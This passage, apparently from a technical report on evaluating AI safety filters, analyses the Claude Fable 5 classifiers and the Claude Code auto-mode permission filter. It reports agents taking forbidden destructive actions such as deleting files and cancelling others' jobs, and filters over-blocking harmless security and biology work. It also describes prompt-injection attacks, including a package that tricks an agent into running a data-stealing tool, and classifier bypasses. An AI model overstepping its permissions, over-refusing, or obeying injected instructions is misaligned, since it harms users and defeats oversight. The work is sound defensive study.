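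Only a trial with real blocks can show how people respond to them. Some will reword the request, some will complain and some will leave. The company should randomly assign whole accounts to the trial rather than single exchanges. Otherwise, a blocked scammer could resend the same message and have a 99% chance of reaching the old filter.

In a trial with 1% of users, a filter at its limit wrongly blocks about 100 exchanges a day. Two weeks gives about 1,400 cases, enough to see which users and kinds of work the filter affects. But the trial will include only about ten scams a day and perhaps no skilled attackers.

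If the company is launching a more dangerous model along with the filter, it should give the trial group limited access to both and keep everyone else on the old model. Full release then brings in determined attackers and specialists whose ordinary work looks like a violation.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 is an example of how deliberately cautious filters affect those specialists. The model came with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice saying so.

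Anthropic announced that these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report, confirms the rerouting and explains that, to launch sooner, the company put robustness and coverage first and left precision for later. Over 1,000 hours of attacks in a bug bounty had produced no universal bypass, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

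The 5% counts sessions and includes correct flags, so it is not a false-block rate. The flags were also spread very unevenly across users. Most users saw none, while biologists had almost every biology question rerouted.

Security researchers had similar trouble. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, found that the model rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, told TechCrunch that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. An error rate can't be calculated from such reports, but they show which tasks fail, unlike an average over all sessions.

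Anthropic at first handled one category differently: the use of Fable to develop competing frontier models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that these safeguards were invisible to the user. They made the model less effective at such work, for example by altering the prompt, without switching models. Fortune (2026) reported sharp criticism from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company.

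Apart from being unfair to users, a hidden intervention is bad for monitoring. Users who don't know that a filter has acted can't report a mistake, and they will probably put the poor answer down to the model. Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with visible rerouting within two days, and it revised the other filters over the summer:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Visible rerouting for work on frontier AI models | Users can see the intervention and object to it |
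| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier, after the bypass found at Amazon | Over 99% of attempts with that technique blocked; more harmless coding flagged |
| 7 August | Biology classifier retrained on rewritten rules | About 85% fewer biology requests rerouted |
| 1 September | Cybersecurity filters revised for Fable 5.1; searching for software vulnerabilities now allowed | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |

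The two large reductions are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% reduction in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer interventions, a count that would include correct ones. It also attributes part of the drop to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities. If 40 of every 100 earlier interventions had involved such searches, the new permission would account for 40 of the 60 eliminated, and better accuracy for only 20.

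The 85% figure has a similar problem. Anthropic first described it as a fall in all biology-related rerouting, but the Fable 5.1 announcement applies it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported it as 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. Users certainly met fewer blocks by September, whichever description is right.

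One benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the remaining interventions reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has lighter safeguards and is open only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. The filters probably caused much of the gap by sending tasks to a weaker model, though some of it may be chance. The benchmark may also contain more security work than most programmers do, so the filters may affect their work less.

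Anthropic evidently measures false positives by category. It says customers pay for some requests that the filters block before any answer in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September. Cybersecurity is not among them, so its filters presumably still have a higher false-positive rate. If Anthropic had published these rates, users would have learned more than they did from the percentage falls.

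Launching with broad filters was still defensible. Anthropic argues that waiting for precise ones would have delayed the model by weeks or months, and a rerouted user at least got an answer from a capable model. The case is weaker for software built on Anthropic's API, where a flagged request gets no answer unless the developer has set up a fallback.

### What to record about each decision

A company can correct a filter after launch only if it can find out what the filter did. The chat service should therefore make observability a launch requirement with its own pass mark: an engineer can pick any decision from the past 30 days and reconstruct how the filter reached it. Each check should leave a record of:

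- the time, the route and the language;
- the policy version;
- the versions of the filter and of the model it protects;
- the score and the threshold;
- the latency, including any timeout;
- the filter's decision, and what the user actually received.

The threshold has to be in the record because it changes. An exchange that scores 97% passes on Monday, when the threshold is 98%, but fails on Friday, when the threshold is 96%. An investigator who has only the score and the decision can't tell whether Monday's filter was working.

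The filter's decision and what the user received need separate log entries because they can differ. In Anthropic's testing, a programming error let testers keep receiving an answer after the filter had flagged it, and a record of the decision alone would have shown a successful block.

Developers who use somebody else's filter can miss its blocks if they monitor only error codes. Unless a developer has configured a fallback, Anthropic's API responds to a blocked Fable request with the code 200, the web's standard code for success, and a reason for stopping. The service would therefore look healthy even when users were getting no answers.

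The service also needs records of the exchanges it allowed, since all the misses are among them. These records are small if they leave out the text of the exchanges. At 500 bytes per check, 20 million checks a day take up about 10 gigabytes.

Engineers can test the records during the shadow run by picking 100 decisions at random, rerunning each with the recorded versions and settings, and comparing the results. Language models don't always produce the same score twice, so the requirement should state how large a difference is acceptable.

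### Why a normal block rate can hide a broken filter

Most monitoring screens show the block rate, because the system can count blocks without human judgement. But the block rate barely changes when the filter stops catching scams, which is the failure that matters most. A filter that just meets the chat service's limits blocks 10,949 exchanges a day. If it caught no scams and kept making the same false blocks, the count would fall to 9,999, a drop of under 9%. A public holiday could easily change the count by that much. The count would rise by about as much if scammers doubled their activity and the filter worked as before.

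Rerouting makes blocks even harder to count, because one mistake by the filter can produce several flags. On Fable, a user who switches back to the model after a block may trigger the filter again, since the original message is still part of the conversation.

The number of valid appeals depends partly on what share of wrongly blocked users appeal. If 2% do, the service gets about 200 valid appeals a day, and a more visible appeal button might double that without any change in the filter. Missed scams produce no appeals, because scammers have no reason to appeal when a scam gets through.

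When two filters reach opposite decisions on an exchange, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 12,000 exchanges a day, they make at least 12,000 errors a day between them, but the count doesn't show which filter made each one. It also leaves out the exchanges that both filters get wrong.

Reviewing disagreements is still a good way to find misses. When Claude assesses its own conversations by the method of Zhang and colleagues, it also notes the kind of harm and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The researchers report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified and has helped them improve their other classifiers.

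People have to measure error rates by regularly reviewing random samples. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen blocked exchanges a day, they should find about 17 real scams when precision is 8.7%. If the filter stops catching scams, they will find none, which would almost never happen by chance at 8.7% precision. To estimate how many scams the filter misses, they also review allowed exchanges, reading more of those with high scores and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

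One day's sample is too small to show gradual change. If 17 of 200 sampled blocks are scams, the 95% Wilson interval for precision runs from 5.4% to 13.2%. The service should check each day's results for signs of a breakdown and combine several weeks of results to estimate error rates.

### Planted tests, alerts and drift

Human review takes hours or days, so the service also needs a faster check, such as sending test items with known answers through the live system every few minutes. An undetected hour-long failure lets through about 42 scams, but a test every five minutes raises the alarm after three or four.

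The planted items should travel by the same routes as users' messages, because a test sent straight to the filter can't detect a route that bypasses it. Planting one item a day on the contractor platforms would probably have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month gap on its first day. The system has to tag the items so that they don't enter the error statistics or get the test account banned, but the filter must not be able to read the tag.

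A fixed set of planted items is best for detecting breakage. If the filter caught 95 of 100 scams at launch and catches 80 of the same 100 today, something in the system has changed. The set should also include permitted items, or a fault that blocks everything will produce a perfect score. A fixed set cannot show that scammers have adopted new methods, so reviewers should keep adding recent scams to a separate set.

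Automatic alerts can track the block rate, timeouts, the spread of scores and the number of decisions recorded. They should respond to falls as well as rises, and compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks. Alerts can still miss failures that affect small groups. The filter blocks about 109 Swahili exchanges a day, and that number varies by chance by about ten up or down. If the filter stopped catching Swahili scams, the count would drop to about 100, which is within that normal variation, so no sensible alert would go off. Planting Swahili scams in the traffic as tests would reveal the failure immediately.

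Too many alerts are nearly as bad as none. Tracking four measures for each combination of ten languages and five routes produces 200 series. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, staff will get about two a day and soon stop reading them. Cutting the chance to 0.1% reduces that to about one every five days.

Gradual change, or drift, is harder to notice than a breakdown. Scammers invent new stories, honest users find new uses for the product, and the product itself changes. Pal and colleagues point out that production agents often get new tools, prompts and data sources, so the description of what an agent may do has to change with them. A filter that still uses an outdated description will block newer features.

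Reviewers can also gradually become stricter or more lenient, which changes the policy in practice even if nobody edits it. To find the cause of a rising error rate, the service can keep a few hundred old items with their original scores and labels, and mix them into the reviewers' work each month. If the filter now scores them differently, someone has changed the filter or something it depends on. If the reviewers now label them differently, their reading of the policy has changed. If the scores and labels both match the originals, the most likely cause is a change in what people are sending.

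### Retesting and rolling back

A test result applies only to the combination of filter, threshold, policy and protected model that the company tested. A change to any of them calls for some of the work to be done again:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Recount both error rates from stored scores; rerun the recorded bypass attempts |
| Filter model or its instructions | Test set, bypass test, replay and shadow run |
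| Protected model | The same, using the new model's answers |
| Policy | Relabel the test items, then repeat all of the above |

A company that buys its filter should ask the vendor to keep the filter on a fixed version and give notice of updates. Otherwise the vendor may change the model without changing its name, and the company will have only the planted items to detect the change.

Engineers sometimes skip retesting when a repair is small or urgent, which is when it is most needed. Anthropic had about two and a half weeks for its June repair, but still knew before release that it would cause more false blocks in ordinary programming. A team that reran only the bypass test would not have learned about the additional false blocks before releasing the same repair.

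Some faults will still get through, so the service should be able to return to the previous version automatically. If an update wrongly blocks 1% of exchanges instead of 0.1%, it causes about 350 wrongful blocks every five minutes, or 4,200 an hour. A system that checks every five minutes and switches back by itself avoids most of them. During the trial with 1% of users, the same fault would cause only three or four wrongful blocks before the switch.

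Automatic rollback needs triggers that attackers can't set off. If a surge in appeals could restore an older, weaker filter, scammers could organise a surge. Timeouts and failures on planted tests are safer triggers, though attackers may also be able to cause timeouts. When the older version has a known bypass, a person should decide whether to restore it, and the system can use the backup filter in the meantime.

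The old version also has to work with everything else that has changed. A probe trained on one model's activations gives meaningless scores on another's, so the company should store tested combinations of component versions and restore each combination as a whole. It should rehearse the switch before launch.

Being able to withdraw a feature from only some users also helps. On 12 June a US government order restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The chat service may not be able to check nationality either, but it can have separate switches for each route, file type and customer.

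### How much to keep, and for how long

Sampling, appeals and reconstruction all work better when the company keeps what people wrote, but staff can misuse stored conversations and thieves can steal them. At the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic decided to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who could previously choose to have nothing stored. Its reasons were that some attacks become visible only across many requests and that stored examples help to find false positives. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looked at it.

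CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the rule led Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models and prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting them. Within three months Anthropic had offered an alternative, which its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems look for misuse over a rolling period, and the customer's staff review any flags.

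Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default minimum storage period for these models, including Fable 5.2, released in November, so the headline about dropping the requirement slightly overstates the change. Eligible customers can have nothing stored for a limited time, until the new system is ready for them. The filters that block requests in real time apply to everyone.

The new arrangement suits a bank that fears stolen passwords, because the bank wants to know about misuse and has staff who may lawfully read the records. The case for it is weaker if the customer is misusing the model, because the flags would go to that customer. It also makes it harder for Anthropic to measure error rates, because the company depends on customers to report which flags were wrong.

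The chat service can keep much less text than Anthropic does. Each day it needs about 12,200 allowed exchanges for its reviews and the 10,949 blocked ones for appeals, together about 0.23% of traffic. It can keep that text for 30 days, or longer while an appeal is open, and keep only the decision records for the rest. But then it can't search past traffic for a newly discovered scam, or connect one scammer's harmless-looking messages across several accounts. That is probably acceptable for scams, but the case for keeping everything for a month is much stronger for help with biological weapons, where a single overlooked project could kill thousands.

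Invented test data can replace only some of these records. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons without sharing users' conversations or classified information. They generated hundreds of test questions from the agency's examples. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions with no false positives. It labelled 96.2% of the questions correctly overall, which implies that only about 27% of them were harmless. If there were 300 questions, about 80 were harmless, and by the rule of three the true false-block rate could be nearly 4%. On real traffic, that would be almost 40 times the chat service's limit. Only a sample of real conversations could rule out a rate that high.

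## Comparing a filter with the check it replaces

A new filter usually replaces a person, an older filter or no check at all. Users are better off if its errors do less harm than those of whatever it replaces, even if it still misses a lot. Auto mode, the filter that approves or blocks actions in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, is a well-documented example. Anthropic introduced it as an optional preview in March 2026, made it the default for most subscribers in August, and later extended the default to every plan. Outside researchers have tested it twice on the same set of tasks.

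### What auto mode checks

In manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks the user before most commands and file changes. In auto mode, the filter decides instead. It reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't read the files, web pages or command output that the agent has seen, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. As a result, the filter often lacks facts. For example, if the agent proposes to cancel a numbered job on a shared computer cluster, the filter may not be able to tell whose job it is.

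Many actions never reach the filter. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, auto mode approves most read-only actions without a check, along with most edits to files in the user's working directory. Anthropic reasons that developers can review and undo such edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a project. Commands that match a narrow rule set by the user, such as one allowing a particular test script, also skip the filter. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one allowing any Python program. If the filter returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

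### The March figures

In Anthropic's March tests, the full filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones, while its quick first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% and missed 6.6%. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, and misses on 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted while trying too hard to help. If the 17% represents nine misses out of 52, the true rate would be between about 9% and 30%. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure is probably an average over repeated runs, and the 17% may be too.

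The 52 actions were in the test because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a filter may also have trouble detecting. The set also can't show how well people catch dangerous actions, since some of the actions are there only because a person caught them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the filter might treat that related request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

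Anthropic argued that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". Auto mode is a large improvement for a developer who has switched off all permission prompts, and so has a miss rate of 100%, but it might be worse for one who reads every prompt carefully. Anthropic said it meant auto mode for the first kind of developer, and for tasks where careful approval isn't worth the effort. That was a sound case for offering the filter as an option. A default also affects people who leave the prompts on and approve nearly everything, and the March tests didn't measure how many dangerous actions those people catch.

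### The independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files and branches (separate lines of work on a program). The requests varied in how vague they were, how many targets they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. In each case, there were similar targets beside the ones the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model judged each one against an answer key, and a person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

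| Actions | Forbidden | Missed | Permitted | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| Checked by the filter | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the filter | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The miss rate of 81% is 64 percentage points above Anthropic's 17%. Unchecked file edits account for about 11 of those points, since the rate falls to 70.3% without them. The test may exaggerate the effect of unchecked edits because it kept the records of its simulated jobs and stored files in the project folder, where the agent could "delete" a stored file by editing a list. If a company kept such files in cloud storage, editing a local list would not delete them. Unchecked edits matter more in projects whose files control live systems.

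The rest of the difference comes from the tasks. The filter blocked 30% of the forbidden actions it checked and 32% of the permitted ones, so it couldn't distinguish between them on these requests.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the main reason when they reran the requests on newer versions of Claude Code and two competing products. Claude Code's filter missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions and wrongly blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. Across the three products, 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke rules that were not in the request or anything else the agent had read. For example, some requests mentioned "the stale jobs", but the answer key allowed the agent to cancel only the user's own jobs.

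The researchers then added a statement to each request naming the owner, environment and component that the agent was allowed to touch. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its false-block rate fell from 42% to 2%. Real users would probably gain less, because these statements came from the answer key and were always complete. Three runs with the original requests produced 13, 10 and 16 misses on the same 24 actions, so one run on a set this small gives only a rough estimate.

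The stress test is good evidence that auto mode is unreliable when a request doesn't state its limits, as Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned. It doesn't show whether a person would do better, because it didn't include people. A user who knows which jobs are theirs has information the filter lacks, but that helps only if the user reads the prompt.

Ji and colleagues compared auto mode with no checks. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks without checks and 42 with auto mode. A difference of four tasks, with one run of each, is weak evidence that auto mode helps on vague requests.

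### The evidence for making it the default

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the filter with people on the same commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that testers refused 13.6% of these commands and auto mode blocked 89%:

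| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Only the 806 disagreements help show which check is better. If the testers and the filter were equally good, the disagreements would split roughly evenly, but they split 800 to 6. Chance can't explain that, so any doubt has to be about the study's design.

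The testers worked in a practice environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so they probably took less care than developers at work. People did much better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who approved each action themselves let through 96 of the 238 actions that went too far, so they stopped about 60%.

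However, seven of the 18 actions went too far, which would make most people more alert. Real work is closer to a long session with a single dangerous prompt. In Anthropic's study, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

Surveys and records of real work also suggest that many developers give approvals little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes made by agents and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points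 with experience. Neither study counted the dangers that reviewers missed, but both make a low catch rate among ordinary users more believable.

Anthropic also points out that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence, because an approval rate alone can't show whether people are tired, careless or right. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against treating repeated approvals as a user's settled preference, since they may reflect fatigue.

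More importantly, the tester study gives no false-block rate for either side. The 0.4% false-block rate measured in March suggests that auto mode's high catch rate doesn't come from blocking nearly everything, but Anthropic has changed the filter since then.

Anthropic's analysis of real sessions covers developers working on their own projects, which the tester study couldn't. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own modes, and a model graded the harm.

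The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would be harmful, and the ranking would reverse. Anthropic would have to publish the number of flagged sessions and the total for each mode to rule this out.

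### Attacks on auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the filter by inserting invented attacks into records of real programming sessions. After Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks the filter had missed, Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

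The result on unseen attacks is more convincing because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. It shows that the fix works on more than the examples Apollo shared, but not how well the new version would stop an attacker who adapts to it, since Apollo compared both versions on the same attacks. Anthropic also reports no false-block rates for this retest, so part of the improvement could come from blocking more overall.

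Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If the attempts had been independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.4% on the attack success rate for each model. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and repeating a failed attack mostly confirms that the same attack fails. For new scenarios, a more cautious upper limit is 3/72, or about 4%.

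Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who could practise on the newer models with auto mode on might succeed more often. Even with auto mode off, the attacks succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average against Anthropic's latest models. The filter therefore had almost nothing left to stop, so the result is better evidence for the models' resistance than for the filter's effectiveness.

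The same test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent filter. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review switched on. Both conditions used the same scenarios, so the difference is a reasonable estimate of the review's effect.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompting but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. He described an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a download tool before running the package's tests, and the tool secretly steals data. He didn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it.

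Commands can have hidden effects even without an attacker. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. A person who saw only the command would probably have approved it too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and 31 involved approval prompts that gave the user too little information.

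Replacing the person with a filter doesn't help in such cases, because the filter lacks the same facts. *Shall We Approve?* describes a system that first runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and reports what changed. This was enough to block the deployment tool and added about half a second to each allowed command.

### Running a fair comparison

The first step is to find out what people would do without the filter. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks off. If users in the other sessions caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the paid testers did, users as a whole would catch about 10%. If they caught 60%, the overall figure would be 45%. Auto mode caught 89% of obvious dangers, well above both figures. On vague requests, it caught 30% to 58% of the forbidden actions it checked, so attentive users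 might do better there.

Evaluators can easily overestimate how well a product's human reviewers will perform. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 policies for deciding which of an agent's cases to send to a person. Raising the assumed success rate of human review from 80% to 85% increased the number of policies that met the reliability requirement from 318 to 472, with no change to the agents. People in the two permission experiments had success rates far below 80%.

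A default that helps most users can still be worse for careful ones, so they need a way to opt out. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action himself when the agent can change live systems. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes.

Both checks then have to be tested on the same items. For the chat service, the realistic alternative to a new filter is the old one, since nobody could read ten million exchanges a day. Suppose the company runs both filters on its 311 test scams. The new filter catches 12 that the old one misses, and the old one catches 4 that the new one misses. If the filters were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the company needs more test scams before it can be confident that the new filter is better.

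People are harder to test because the test has to take place during their own work and last long enough for them to get tired. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests slipping wrong but harmless proposals into a reviewer's normal work and stopping them before they take effect. A company could do this with its own developers for a few weeks and run the filter on the same proposals. The set should include vague requests as well as obvious dangers, because users' main advantage over the filter is knowing what they meant.

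The comparison also has to count both misses and false blocks. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's filter a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the model refused every request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another test, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Suppose 1,000 developers' agents propose 100,000 actions a day that need a check, and 100 of these are dangerous. The published figures would give roughly these results:

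| Check | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked | Prompts per developer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical user | 86 | at most 3,000 | 100 |
| Auto mode | 11 | 400 | very few |

The user's 3,000 is an upper limit because users reject 3% of prompts and some of those rejections are correct. The figures come from different tests, and the 11 applies only to obvious dangers, so a company would need to replace them with results from one test on its own work. On these figures, auto mode does better than a typical user on both kinds of error and interrupts far less.

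A company can also use both checks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found in a simulation that sending every action to a person who gets tired is less safe than sending only some of them. Auto mode could ask the user about actions that its first stage flags and its second stage clears. On the March figures, each developer would get about eight prompts a day instead of 100. If developers caught 60% of the dangerous actions in those prompts, the miss rate would fall from 17% to about 11%. If they caught only 13.6%, the miss rate would still be almost 16%.

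## Deciding to deploy, restrict or hold back

After the tests, trial runs and comparisons, the company first checks a few conditions that must be met however good the other results are. It then compares each measurement with the limit it set before testing. If the filter misses a limit, the company estimates the harm under each available option, including delay. The person responsible for the decision then records the choice, the reasons for it, and the events that would lead the company to reconsider it.

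### Conditions that can't be traded away

A company should not launch with a filter if it hasn't measured both error rates, doesn't know the coverage, or can't switch the filter off or return to an earlier version.

Without the error rates and the coverage, the company can't estimate the harm from any option, so it can't compare them. A very small test barely measures the error rates, because a filter that catches ten scams out of ten could still miss 26% of all scams. A small company enforcing a mild rule doesn't need thousands of test items, but it should base its decision on the worst error rate in the confidence interval.

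The off switch matters because some of the estimates will be wrong. Switching off the weapons filter alone would leave the model unprotected, so the switch must also stop the model from answering questions about weapons.

The company can trade the miss rate, the false-block rate, speed and running cost against one another, but it needs a written waiver for any trade that breaches a limit. The company set separate limits for each language so that a better average can't make up for a failure in one of them.

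### Options short of a full launch

| Option | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Removes features or languages that the filter handles badly | Honest users lose them too |
| Vetted users only | Fewer people who would misuse the product | Shuts out honest people without credentials; thieves can steal accounts |
| Human review of flags | Fewer false blocks | Does nothing about misses |
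| Less capable model for risky topics | Makes each false flag less costly | Useless if the weaker model can do the same harm |
| Delay | Prevents all harm from the launch | Also postpones all the benefits |

The right option depends on which limit the filter failed to meet. Human review suits a filter that blocks too much, but the chat service would need about 60 reviewers if each of its 10,949 daily flags took two minutes to review.

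Rerouting to a weaker model lets the company flag more requests. If a user finds rerouting a fifth as bad as a block, the probability of misuse at which the company should act falls from about 0.5% to 0.1%. Rerouting works for nerve agents, where a weak model lacks the knowledge to help, but not for scams, because almost any model can write a convincing fake message from a bank.

If violations were ten times rarer among vetted users, the filter's precision for them would fall from 8.7% to under 1% at the same error rates, and nearly every block would affect an honest professional. A company that vets its users should therefore usually set a higher blocking threshold for them.

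Delaying deployment is worthwhile only if the company uses the time to fix something specific. When it decides to delay, the company should specify the result that would end the delay and the date of the next review.

### Who should decide

The team that built the filter should present the evidence but not make the decision. Its members have a deadline, and after months of explaining individual misses, they will find it easy to explain away the next one. The decision should go to someone who is accountable for the harm and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date. In the chat service, that person is the head of safety, who can already grant waivers.

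The builders know weaknesses that no test has revealed. The head of safety can ask each of them to write down how they would get past the filter, and then have the testers try those methods.

Separating the roles helps less if the final decision-maker also wants the launch. At OpenAI, for example, the leadership that can overrule the internal safety group is also responsible for revenue. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has rules for disputes and conflicts of interest. Outside assessors can produce evidence that a company would not have chosen to collect, even if they have no vote on the release.

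### A safety case for serious misuse

For a harm such as a biological weapon, the decision can rest on a safety case. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has to show that the harm the assistant adds stays below the limit T. It builds the estimate in five steps:

1. Testers try to get a set of dangerous requests answered. From their results, the developer estimates E(r), the total time a person needs to evade the safeguards for r requests. This includes time lost to account bans.
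2. Experts estimate the risk without the assistant. They need the number of serious attempts a year, the damage from a success, how long people persist before giving up, and their chance of success after each length of time.
3. Tests of the unprotected model show how much it would raise that chance, and how many requests a day (Q) a novice could make.
4. The developer delays the unprotected model's success curve by the time spent on evasion.
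5. The developer subtracts the expected harm without the assistant from the expected harm with it, and compares the difference with T.

The fourth step uses this formula, where p is the chance of success after a given time:

p_protected( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unprotected( r/Q )

A person who has got r answers is as likely to succeed as someone with an unprotected model, but getting those answers takes E(r) longer, and some people will give up before then.

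In an invented example, there is one attempt a year, a successful attempt causes 1,000 deaths, and the limit T is eight added deaths a year. With the unprotected model, the chance of success is zero for the first 20 days and then rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. With the protected model, testers need 30 days to find a universal bypass, after which they can get answers freely, so the chance of success follows the same curve 30 days later.

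| Gives up after | Share of people | Success without the assistant | Success with it, unprotected | Success with it, protected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 days | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 120 days | 10% | 2% | 10% | 7% |
| Weighted average | | 0.35% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

Multiplying the averages by 1,000 gives 3.5 expected deaths a year without the assistant, 28 with the assistant but no safeguards, and 10 with the assistant and safeguards. The safeguards cut the added deaths from 24.5 to 6.5, which is within the limit. They are least effective against the most persistent tenth of people, who account for seven of the remaining ten deaths.

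By the same calculation, added deaths reach eight when evading the system takes just over 26 days, so the system should fail the test if skilled testers can evade it in less time.

The developer has to keep updating its risk estimate after launch, because far more people will be looking for bypasses. In Clymer and colleagues' proposal, testers keep working and search social media and black markets for bypasses, as attackers would. The developer also buys bypasses there when the price falls to what a novice might pay. It recalculates the risk as results come in, and must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate passes T.

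### Where the safety case is weakest

The number of attempts a year is probably the hardest input to defend. With two attempts instead of one, the added deaths in the example rise from 6.5 to 13, and the system fails. Nobody can tell whether there is one secret attempt a year or two. The formula also assumes the same number of attempts with and without the assistant. If a second person tried only because the assistant existed, the added deaths would be 16.5.

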